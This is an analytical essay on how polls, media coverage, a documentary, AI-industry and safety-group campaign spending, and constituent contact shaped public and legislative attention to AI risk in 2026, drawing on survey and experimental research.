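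Answers to questions about slowing AI down depend just as much on wording. Quinnipiac found that 30% favoured stopping the development of powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and another 47% favoured slowing it down. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a mid-September Politico survey in which 48% supported a pause to reduce risks and 31% wanted development to continue. CBS News found little support for stopping because it asked about stopping completely. All three results are compatible with a public that wants delay and safety checks but not a permanent ban.

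In a survey reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 64% of adults held that view and 8% thought development was too slow. In an Atlanta Journal-Constitution poll, nearly seven in ten likely Georgia voters said the government should do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. Neither poll has an earlier reading for comparison, so they can't show whether opinion has changed.

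### Extinction still ranks last, but many people fear it

After a summer of AI incidents, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked people whether the growth of AI carried a high risk of various harms. Existential risk ranked last, as it had in the Seismic Foundation's research.

| Possible harm | Share who saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
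| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Although extinction ranks last, a third of Americans consider it a high risk. In the Politico survey, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20% saw a significant risk, a similar share in total. Quinnipiac got a much higher figure, 73%, by asking whether people were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who puts the chance at 2% could reasonably say they were concerned.

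When Navigator asked people to choose their two biggest concerns about AI, safety and security came first, with 44%. That option combined cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons with AI threatening humanity, and many people may have chosen it because of scams. The result therefore may not contradict Seismic, although it appears to. Quinnipiac asked which danger worried people more, and 52% chose people using AI to do harm, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

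### Do people worry because of the news?

People may also learn to worry by using AI themselves. Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025) compared the two explanations in *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. In August 2023 they asked 1,000 American adults how worried they were that AI would spread misinformation during the 2024 presidential election. They also asked how often people came across news about AI, where they got it, and whether they had used tools such as ChatGPT.

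About 83% were at least somewhat concerned. Having used an AI tool made no detectable difference, but people who followed AI news more often were more likely to worry. Each step up a seven-point scale of news use multiplied the odds of concern by 1.28, which would raise an 83% chance of being concerned to about 86%. Getting AI news from television multiplied the odds by 1.47, and this link was strongest among people aged 65 and over.

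This fits the idea that worry about AI comes from the media, but it is weak evidence that television causes it. Anxious people may watch more news, and the researchers surveyed everyone only once, so they could not tell which came first. They also counted people who answered "don't know" as unconcerned. People who follow AI news are presumably less likely to give that answer, so part of the link may reflect awareness of the problem rather than fear of it.

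The study's estimates for podcasts and print were also positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so it does not rule out an effect from other media. The question was about election misinformation, which television news covers heavily, so the result may not carry over to fears of losing control of AI.

The news people followed in those years contained little about extinction. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify 16,312 articles that described a negative effect of AI and to sort the effects into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

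| Type of risk | Share of the articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The percentages are approximate. The researchers checked a sample of the model's labels by hand and found that about 15% were plainly wrong. They also had to leave out most of the articles they had hoped to include, many because of paywalls.

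Existential risk got about one-seventh as much coverage as societal risk and ranks below jobs in the polls, as agenda-setting would predict. The environment fits that prediction less well, because it got the least coverage of all, yet 61% of Georgia voters opposed building more data centres for AI in October 2026, and opponents named the environmental impact among their top concerns. Coverage may have changed since 2024, or people may have formed their views from nearby data centres and local electricity bills. Zucker argues that people have less need of the news on issues they experience directly.

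### One film among many events

The share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues rose from 16% in September 2026 to 21% in early October, after *The AI Doc* reached Netflix on 15 September. The timing alone does not show that the film caused the rise, because other events may also have contributed. Reports on the July attack on Hugging Face had come out a few weeks before the release. Days before it, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI had backed him. The campaign for the November midterm elections was also under way.

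The earlier figures give some reason to doubt that the film caused the rise. The film came out in cinemas in March and on Peacock in May, but AI gained only 4 points as a priority in the eight months from December to August, then another 10 in about two months. The faster rise had begun by September, when Navigator's figure was 5 points higher than in August. This could be a delayed effect of the film, but the attack and the warnings from company heads are at least as plausible as causes.

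The size of the film's audience also limits its possible direct effect. If 4% of adults watched it in its first three weeks on Netflix, and one in ten of those viewers newly put AI among the top five issues as a result, the national figure would rise by 0.4 points. At that rate, half of all adults would have had to watch the film for it to account for the whole 5-point rise. It could have had a larger effect through publicity and conversation, as *The Day After* probably did, but those effects are even harder to separate from those of the news.

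The news could also have increased the film's audience. Democracy Now!, an American news programme, interviewed Daniel Roher and Tristan Harris on 8 October and presented the film alongside the AI-driven hacks since its release. Viewers who had just read about the attack may have found the film more believable. If the film persuaded them only because of the attack, there is no single correct way to divide the effect between the two.

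Daily surveys that asked the same question from August onwards would help establish the order of events. A jump before 15 September could not be due to the Netflix release. However, Amodei's call and the release were so close together that their effects would be hard to separate even with daily figures, and an effect of 0.4 points would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. With about 16% of people choosing AI, each of two surveys would need roughly 65,000 respondents to reduce the margin of error on the change to 0.4 points.

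Researchers could also compare countries. Netflix announced the September release for the United States, while news of the attack and of Amodei's call spread worldwide. If the priority people gave AI rose equally in countries where they couldn't watch the film, the news would explain the rise better than the film would. A larger rise in the United States would be harder to interpret, because Americans also had an election campaign and more coverage of the companies. Researchers could test the film's effect again if it were released elsewhere later, in a quieter month.

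Surveying the same people before and after the release would still leave selection bias, because people who were becoming worried about AI in September had more reason to choose the film. Netflix could provide the best evidence with a field experiment that features the film on the home pages of a random half of its subscribers and then surveys both halves. It has enough subscribers to detect a very small effect, and it already uses random tests to choose what people see on its home page.

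## How rival campaigns and party loyalty change the effect

Attention can make an issue more important to voters without determining which side benefits. Groups backed by the AI industry raised hundreds of millions of dollars to influence the AI debate and made the subject more visible to voters in the process, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Adverts meant to win support for lighter rules may therefore have prompted people who already wanted stricter ones to ask candidates about AI.

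### Hearing both sides at once, or weeks apart

Most of the experiments described so far gave people one message, but in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave many participants opposing ones. They asked people about a proposal to limit urban growth. Some read that limits would protect open space, some that limits would make housing more expensive, and some read both. Other groups read arguments that people had found weaker in an earlier test, such as a claim that voters did not know enough to decide.

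A strong argument moved opinion when people read it alone, but two strong arguments on opposite sides largely cancelled out, leaving people with opinions close to those of people who had read neither. A strong argument beat a weak one even when participants read the weak one twice, so repetition mattered less than strength. However, "strong" here means only that people found an argument convincing, so a misleading argument can count as strong.

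*Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) reports two experiments on the timing of opposing messages, one about urban growth and the other about the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law. Messages that arrived together cancelled each other out. When they arrived days or weeks apart, most people ended up closer to the side they had heard last, because the earlier message had faded. But people who had weighed the first message carefully tended to keep the opinion they had formed.

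The half-life of nine and a half weeks estimated from Howell's cinema audience roughly indicates the advantage of being seen last. Suppose a documentary moves a viewer's opinion of AI regulation 4 points in favour, and six weeks later an equally strong advert moves it 4 points against. By then about 2.6 points of the first effect remain, so the viewer is 1.4 points more opposed to regulation than at the start. If she had seen both on the same evening, the two effects would have cancelled out.

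A campaign can't always go last, and many people will hear only one side. The choice of argument matters too. An advert about competition with China could be a strong reply to a film about extinction, since most people in the CBS News survey thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. No published experiment seems to have tested those two messages against each other.

### Creators for hire on both sides

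The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI pay creators to cover the dangers of AI, and the AI industry has used the same method. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported the launch of Build American AI, which runs adverts about policy instead of candidates. It is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Both groups want AI rules set federally rather than by states.

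In April 2026 the marketing agency SM4 began offering influencers on TikTok and Instagram $5,000 for each video about China and AI. Build American AI supplied the brief. According to *The Influence Machine*, which draws on Taylor Lorenz's reporting for WIRED, the sample scripts had influencers talk about China stealing American jobs, and one had the influencer declare herself "Team USA". SM4 wanted women who posted about family and lifestyle and whose followers leaned left.

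The nurse with the cooking clips is close to the viewer SM4 had in mind. The choice of messenger also fits the experiment by Chmel and colleagues, in which creators who seldom discussed politics changed policy views with relatively few political videos. But participants followed the same creators for months, so the experiment can't show what a single $5,000 clip achieves.

### What the election money bought

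Far more money went into the November 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future's main opponent was Public First, a network that supports stricter rules and received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
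|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent backers | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives lower figures. It puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want more safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds. These figures cover spending on federal candidates that the groups had reported to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) by 6 November, whereas the $63 million is Public First's own number. On either count, the industry's side spent less on these elections than its opponents did.

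Many of Leading the Future's 41 winning candidates were in safe seats and might have won anyway. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the next morning.

Those defeats don't show that the adverts failed, either. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans the AI super PACs backed had lost, but Republicans lost in many places that year and Democrats took control of Congress. Senator Darline Graham lost her seat in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points. She had more than $4 million in support from a group linked to Leading the Future, and nobody knows whether she would have lost by more without it.

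The campaign over Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, is just as hard to interpret. Piper (2026) wrote in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Bores had gained support in a Democratic primary for Congress after Leading the Future attacked him. He lost the primary the day after the article was published, although Public First had spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him. But the attacks also roused AI safety advocates, and Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

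Leading the Future and its rivals put most of their money into the primaries. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two largest networks spent $50.7 million on primaries but only 5% of their direct spending on contested general-election races. The Intercept attributed this retreat from the general election to public hostility to data centres and AI.

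Voters' hostility to AI and data centres may not help people who warn about extinction as much as the results suggest. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined two subjects, so someone angry about her electricity bill could give that answer without thinking about superintelligence. Of the 41 local votes on data centres that Gage counted, 40 went against the industry. These votes could stop a data centre from being built in one town, but they set no safety rules for AI models.

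### When party leaders take sides

Most people don't study a new issue in detail. The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that they rely instead on politicians and commentators they already trust. While those leaders agree, or say little, supporters of different parties hold similar views. If the leaders then take opposing positions, the supporters who follow politics closely hear about it first, and their views diverge. People who pay less attention change their views later or not at all.

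A programme that gets people to follow the politics of AI may also teach them which side their party is on, which is a problem for anyone who wants to inform the public.

In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested how much party positions can override arguments. They gave Americans arguments about oil drilling and immigration, and varied what participants heard about the parties. When the parties did not seem far apart, participants tended to favour the side with the stronger argument. When the parties seemed sharply divided, participants followed their own party even if its argument was weaker, and were more confident in their opinions.

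Climate change is an example of how a messenger can contribute to such a split. Al Gore ran for president as the Democratic candidate six years before *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, so Republicans had a reason to distrust the film before hearing its argument. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that Republican scepticism about climate change tended to follow news coverage of what Democratic politicians said about it. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a prominent supporter can put off the other party even when opponents don't campaign.

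AI has not fully followed that course so far. When Pew surveyed Americans in 2025, about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right endorsed the same declaration of AI policy priorities as Bernie Sanders and Ralph Nader on the left. The declaration called for keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. These aims are broad, and people who agree on them may still disagree about a particular bill.

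Campaign money has also crossed party lines. Public First Action, part of the Public First network, announced a $15 million campaign for Republicans who had backed safeguards, including Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. The campaign also featured Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on adverts for Donalds, who later publicly supported state regulation that the group's funders oppose.

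The 2026 campaign pushed the parties apart in some ways. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler described Democrats running against the AI industry in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, while Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, promised technology executives a flood of subpoenas. If Democrats use their new majorities to investigate AI companies, Republican politicians may start defending those companies, and Republican voters may follow.

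Voters had not divided neatly by party by November. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of them said AI would do society more harm than good. Even if Democrats had won 55% of the vote and all their voters had given that answer, about a quarter of the other voters would have had to give it too. The true share was probably much higher, since some Democratic voters must like AI. A stronger test will come when pollsters repeat the same questions in 2027 and can see whether the gap between the parties has grown, particularly among people who follow politics closely.

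*The AI Doc* received some partisan coverage when it reached Netflix. Democracy Now!, a left-leaning programme, interviewed its director sympathetically, while RedState, a conservative site, called it an "AI doomer doc". The headline of *What Are the Odds?* (Becker, 2026) hinted that the release was deliberately timed, because a "kill switch" bill had reached the Senate. The article's tags included "AI propaganda" and "Barack Obama", although the senator behind the bill was a Republican. The headline shows how easily a commentator can turn a documentary about AI into a story about political opponents, but one headline doesn't show what Republican viewers thought of the film.

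### What viewers know about who paid

TikTok videos praising a candidate often don't name a sponsor, although television adverts for candidates must. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates*, first published by The New York Times, found no federal rule that makes influencers disclose payments for political support. The Federal Trade Commission requires disclosure of paid commercial posts but exempts political messages. The Federal Election Commission has received several proposals for social media rules but hasn't acted on any of them.

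Four states have their own rules, which apply only to state and local elections. In June 2026, Representative Mark Takano introduced a bill to require anyone paid by a candidate or political committee to disclose the payment. He admitted that campaigns could get around it by paying through a chain of contractors. If a non-profit paid for a video that promotes AI without mentioning an election, the bill probably wouldn't cover that either.

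Platforms can make it harder to disclose paid political posts. TikTok bans such posts, so labeling a video as one could get it removed. Sander Jennings, an influencer, said that he and the campaign of Katie Porter, a candidate for governor of California, had therefore agreed to put the disclosure in the comments. It ended up in a hidden section for comments that TikTok flags as possibly offensive.

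Campaigners on both sides of the AI debate have left out information their audiences would want. SM4's influencers were to present the message about China as their own opinion, without mentioning Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. *The AI Doc* did not mention the Future of Life Institute's funding of Tristan Harris's organisation. The influencers' fees were for delivering a particular message, whereas Harris presumably held his views already.

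Labels on sponsored content can help only if people notice them. In *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people a news page containing a sponsored article, and fewer than 8% recognised the article as advertising. In 2020, Martin Eisend and colleagues reviewed many such experiments and found that disclosure makes people more likely to recognise advertising and somewhat less favourable to the brand and the source. Most of those experiments concerned products. When Anand and colleagues labelled German news stories as sponsored, readers still learned nearly as much from them.

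Naming an advert's sponsor may affect viewers more than labelling it "sponsored". In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found that political adverts from unfamiliar groups could persuade people better than adverts from a candidate, and that telling people about a group's donors reduced this advantage. A name like Build American AI means little to most viewers. They might take its message differently if told that the group is linked to OpenAI's president, just as they might take a rival advert differently if told that its sponsor thinks AI could kill everyone.

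### Whether alarming language encourages violence

After somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, Chris Lehane of OpenAI and others in the industry blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The industry's worry is plausible, because a person who believes that a company is about to kill his family could decide that violence is justified, and the more people hear the warning, the more likely it is to reach somebody unstable.

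Advocates had answered similar charges before the attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the book with Nate Soares, has long distinguished between governments enforcing a treaty, by force if necessary, and individuals attacking people. He opposes such attacks and says they would not stop AI. PauseAI, a protest group, requires non-violence at its events. Advocates can also point out that they were not the only source of the fear, since Altman himself signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

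The attacker appears to have read the book, but this is weak evidence that it led him to violence. He could have sought it out because he was already angry or afraid, and looking only at his case ignores all the readers who didn't turn violent.

Experiments on violent language offer limited support for the industry's charge. Nathan Kalmoe found in *Fueling the Fire* (2014) that mildly violent metaphors, such as politicians promising to "fight", increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. But he measured attitudes rather than attacks, and a forecast that AI will kill people is different from a metaphor about fighting. If a message led one person in ten million to attack somebody, an experiment with 10,000 participants would almost certainly record no attacks.

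## How legislators respond to public attention and to messages from constituents

A legislator may vote on hundreds of bills a year, most of which her voters never hear about. Whether a film or campaign affects her vote depends partly on whether she thinks voters are watching and whether she knows what they want. Political scientists have studied both questions, mostly for issues other than AI.

### Business does best when few people are watching

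The political scientist Pepper Culpepper gave the best-known argument for why salience matters, writing in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010) that business power falls as political salience rises. His main evidence came from the rules on buying and selling companies in Europe and Japan. These rules can affect many workers, but few people base their votes on them, so politicians gain little by mastering the subject and tend to defer to managers who already have. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) attributes the managers' influence to this deference and to their skill at lobbying, not to campaign donations.

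British AI policy shares some of these features. lgonza found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies, as lgonza acknowledges, and a count of meetings can't show who persuaded whom. But if Culpepper is right, this imbalance matters most while voters pay little attention.

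Culpepper's argument implies that companies should now find it harder to get their way in the United States, where AI has recently risen among voters' priorities. However, parts of a prominent issue can remain obscure. For example, someone who worries about AI may never hear about a clause on who can inspect a company's safety tests. *Quiet politics in tumultuous times*, which revisits the argument in an era of louder, populist politics, concludes that quiet lobbying seems "alive and well".

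The sociologist Paul Burstein, who reviews studies of what influences policy, once concluded that public opinion had a substantial effect, especially on salient issues, but his later work found less influence. *The Determinants of Public Policy* (Burstein, 2020) examined factors such as public opinion, interest groups and the balance between parties, and found that they had no effect more often than not. The factors that gave policymakers the most information about what the public wanted had more influence than the rest. *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024), which had not yet been peer reviewed, covered two decades of articles that estimated the effects of both opinion and advocacy, and found that most often neither influenced policy.

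Letters and opinion polls may still have some effect despite these findings. Researchers often measure opinion and policy crudely, which can hide a real effect, and the 2024 paper acknowledges that better measurement might reveal one. But researchers may also favour prominent issues, on which opinion is most likely to matter, and so overestimate its influence overall. Burstein avoided that problem in an earlier book by studying a representative sample of policies.

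Policy historians give advocacy groups more credit than Burstein's reviews do, in which advocacy often has no measurable effect. Matt Grossmann, a political scientist, compiled 790 significant changes in American domestic policy since 1945. According to Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), policy historians cited interest groups as a cause more often than public opinion, the media or events. Many of those groups claimed to represent the public rather than an industry. This is limited evidence that groups such as ControlAI can change policy, because Grossmann's list contains only changes that happened and so leaves out groups that lobbied for years and got nothing. Historians may also find it easier to credit a named organisation than a gradual change in public opinion.

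### Whether politicians follow the public or lead it

Politicians and voters tend to take an interest in the same issues, but politicians sometimes do so first. Officials told the political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro that the government tracked public opinion to lead it rather than pander to it. Politicians can also change people's minds. In *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, Broockman and Butler found that constituents who received a letter from their state legislator taking the opposite position on an issue moved towards the legislator's side, compared with constituents who received no letter. If a senator spends a month warning about AI and public concern then rises, her campaign may therefore have caused the rise.

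Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, used Twitter to work out who usually moves first. They collected 651,116 posts by members of Congress from 2013 and 2014, along with posts by about 25,000 randomly chosen American users, 10,000 people who followed major news outlets, and 10,000 supporters of each party. Software sorted the posts by subject, and the researchers kept 46 political issues, including gun violence, student debt and government surveillance. They then estimated how well each group's recent attention to an issue predicted everyone else's:

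**a group's attention today = its usual attention to the issue + the weighted attention of every group over the previous seven days + an unexplained remainder**

Attention here is roughly the share of a group's posts that are about the issue, on a logarithmic scale. The model also included posts by 36 large news outlets, so that members of Congress would not appear to follow the public when both were following the news.

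The table shows how much extra attention the model predicts from members of Congress, added up over 15 days, after another group's attention to an issue rises by 10 percentage points for one day. The figures are approximate.

| Whose attention rose | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Their own party's supporters | 3 points | 3 points |
| People who followed the news | 2.25 points | 1.75 points |
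| The general public | 2 points | 1.5 points |

The effects in the other direction were smaller. When members of Congress raised their attention by the same amount, Republican supporters, for example, raised theirs by only 0.75 to 1.25 points. But members of Congress talk about politics far more than other people do, so large shifts in their attention are more common.

Barberá and colleagues conclude that legislators mostly follow their own supporters and respond very little to the general public. The gap in the table is smaller than that conclusion suggests. Stronger support for the conclusion is that the general public rarely devotes an extra 10% of its posts to any political issue. A casual viewer like the nurse may therefore be less politically useful to AI campaigners than a committed party supporter, even if she is easier to persuade.

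Media attention also predicted what members of Congress discussed, and it did so better than their discussions predicted media attention. This fits the idea that coverage can reach legislators directly rather than through voters. However, the outlets were large news organisations, not podcasts or documentary makers.

The researchers acknowledge that none of this shows the public influences senators. An event can prompt both groups to post, and ordinary users can do so within minutes, while a senator may wait for an aide to approve the wording. The public would then seem to lead even if it had no influence. Posts also don't show how senators will vote, since a senator who mentions AI every day could still vote against every bill to regulate it.

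### Emails in New Hampshire and phone calls in Michigan

Legislators who receive many letters in favour of a bill tend to vote for it, but this is weak evidence that letters change votes. Supporters may write mainly to legislators who already agree with them, and popular bills attract both letters and votes. Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, avoided these problems by randomly choosing which legislators would hear from their constituents.

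In *Contacting your legislator?*, Bergan reports that in his first experiment, in New Hampshire, emails from constituents raised state legislators' support for smoke-free workplace bills by about 20 percentage points on critical votes. The legislators received an average of only about three emails each, according to *Writing Your Representatives*.

In 2011 Bergan and Rick Cole ran a second experiment, in Michigan, with a health charity campaigning for a law requiring every school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. They randomly divided state legislators into four groups. One group received no calls from the campaign. For the others, the target was 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator, spread evenly over two weeks.

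A consulting firm generated these calls by phoning people in the legislators' districts. The caller described the case of Matt Epling, a Michigan boy who had killed himself after older students assaulted him, and asked whether the person would urge their legislator to vote yes. If the person agreed, the firm connected them directly to the legislator's office. The messages came from real constituents speaking in their own words, although most presumably would not have called that day without the prompt.

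*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) found that legislators in the three groups chosen for calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. More calls did not produce more votes. The group with the most calls showed the weakest effect, but the experiment was too small to tell whether this was more than chance. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so seldom on most issues that a few calls are enough to influence them.

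Both estimates are larger than one might expect from such a small effort, but they are imprecise because Michigan has only 148 state legislators, and a few votes either way would have changed the result noticeably. The true effect might also have been larger than estimated if legislators who received calls mentioned them to colleagues who had not.

Bergan warned that the effect would presumably be smaller on issues that are better known or divide the parties. Bullying in schools got little media attention, and the parties had not taken clear positions on it, although some Republicans suspected that the bill was a way to promote gay rights. The charity had few other activities, so the calls had little competition. A member of Congress deciding how to vote on AI in late 2026 would also hear from companies, party leaders, donors and rival campaigns.

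District size matters too. A New Hampshire state representative serves roughly 3,300 people, while a member of the US House of Representatives serves about 760,000. If the effect depends on the share of the district that writes, a campaign would need to send a member of Congress nearly 700 emails to match three in New Hampshire. But if emails work only when an office would otherwise hear from nobody, any number of them might fail in Congress, where offices always receive messages from constituents.

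The timing also differs, because legislators in both states were about to vote on a particular bill. If a constituent writes that she is worried about AI when no bill exists, her representative has nothing to vote on.

*Turning Out the Grassroots*, based on 21 interviews with state-level environmental activists, lobbyists and legislative staff, is less favourable to email. It concludes that emails are modestly effective under rare conditions, and that personal conversations by phone or face to face remain important. But it also found that messages of all kinds can focus attention on a bill and turn it into a public issue. Interviews can't measure the size of an effect, since staff may not know what swayed a vote or may not want to admit it, but these interviews did cover more than one bill.

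### Legislators who don't know what voters think

Messages can influence a legislator by showing her that people care and which side they are on. An experiment in New Mexico tested the second effect alone. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals before a special legislative session in the summer of 2008. They sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

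The survey's estimates were fairly rough. It averaged about 150 people in each of the 70 districts of New Mexico's lower house, which gave a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Legislators still used the results, which suggests they had little better information.

Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, found too little evidence to conclude that legislators who received the results had influenced colleagues who did not. His earlier reanalysis had suggested that this influence made the true effect nearly twice as large, but it contained a coding error. The correction did not change the original study's finding.

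Congressional staff also misjudge public opinion. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes asked senior staff how much their constituents supported various policies, and found that the estimates were systematically wrong. According to Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion*, the respondents were chiefs of staff and legislative directors from 91 offices, and they judged five proposals, including the repeal of Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups tended to be less accurate.

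Offices that answer academic surveys may differ from those that don't, and 91 is only about a sixth of the 535 offices in Congress. Even so, the finding helps explain how a policy with broad public support can still look risky to a senator's advisers. If staff hear from technology companies every week but hardly ever from constituents, they could easily underestimate support for regulating AI.

Simply making better information available to legislators may not help. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 American legislators to view a website showing their constituents' opinions. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, 11% opened it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who did were no more accurate about those opinions afterwards.

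The two teams offered legislators different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the one from New Mexico. Butler and Nickerson sent each legislator a result about a decision due within weeks. Kalla and Porter asked busy people to visit a website covering many issues, most of which were not about to come to a vote. For a campaign, the lesson is to give a legislator one local number shortly before the decision it concerns.

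Some politicians may also know what voters think and disregard it. A podcast from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, discussed research by Adam Thal, who found that politicians overestimated how many constituents had money troubles. Correcting the mistake did not change the politicians' opinions.

Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found from interviews and a survey, in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, that congressional staff record incoming correspondence but also ask for opinions. For example, a senator preparing an AI bill might ask sympathetic groups to have their members write in. The letters would then arrive before the bill, and anyone looking only at the dates would conclude that the letters had caused it.

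### What ControlAI's emails and meetings produced

ControlAI has the most detailed published figures on AI-risk campaigning aimed at legislators. It started in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts and asked British politicians to sign a statement on superintelligence. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed, according to lgonza. Of these, 93 sat in the House of Commons or the House of Lords and 32 in devolved legislatures such as the Scottish Parliament.

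The group used two main methods, and their results look very different. About three full-time staff briefed politicians in person or online, and subscribers wrote to their representatives.

| | Messages from subscribers | Meetings with staff |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | More than 10,000 emails | More than 160 meetings |
| Reported result | An estimated 5 to 10 signatories | About 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed |
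| Politicians counted | No figure for how many received an email | Only those who agreed to meet |
| Who did the work | Members of the public | About three paid advisers over 16 months |

On these figures, each signature credited to emails took at least 1,000 to 2,000 emails, while about half of the suitable meetings produced a signature. This does not show that one meeting is as effective as a thousand emails.

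The two figures aren't directly comparable because the first is based on messages and the second on politicians. If subscribers' emails had been spread evenly across all 650 members of the Commons, each would have received about 15, and the 5 to 10 who signed would be around 1% of members. That is still far below 48.5%, but politicians who agree to meet ControlAI have already shown some interest, and the meeting figure excludes the many who ignored or refused an invitation. All of ControlAI's signatories at Westminster, however they were recruited, make up only about 6% of the members of the two Houses.

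Multiplying the 48.5% by 160 also wouldn't give the number of signatures that meetings produced, because some of the 160 meetings were with politicians who already supported the campaign, and others may have been second meetings or briefings for officials. Even if each meeting had been with a new politician, a 48.5% rate would give about 78 signatures, leaving 47 people who signed in some other way.

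Meetings and constituent emails also influence each other's results. An MP might accept a meeting because 20 constituents had emailed her, then sign at the end of it. Her signature would count as a success for the meeting, although she might have declined the meeting without the emails. Conversely, an MP who had met ControlAI's staff might not feel safe signing until constituents wrote to her.

Neither method has a comparison group, and some politicians would have signed anyway after reading about AI in a newspaper. ControlAI could test its emails by asking subscribers to write in a random half of constituencies and comparing signatures, but an effect of only 5 to 10 signatures would be easy to miss. About half of the 93 Westminster signatories were MPs, and with that many signatures, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about seven between the two halves. Counting how many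 MPs replied or agreed to a meeting would be a more sensitive test.

lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, gained 246 supporters in about five and a half years, or 45 a year, compared with ControlAI's 94. The comparison deserves caution because of the writers' declared ties to ControlAI, which also had the chance to comment on their draft. They published their reasoning for criticism, but they also chose the rival campaigns and decided how demanding each request was.

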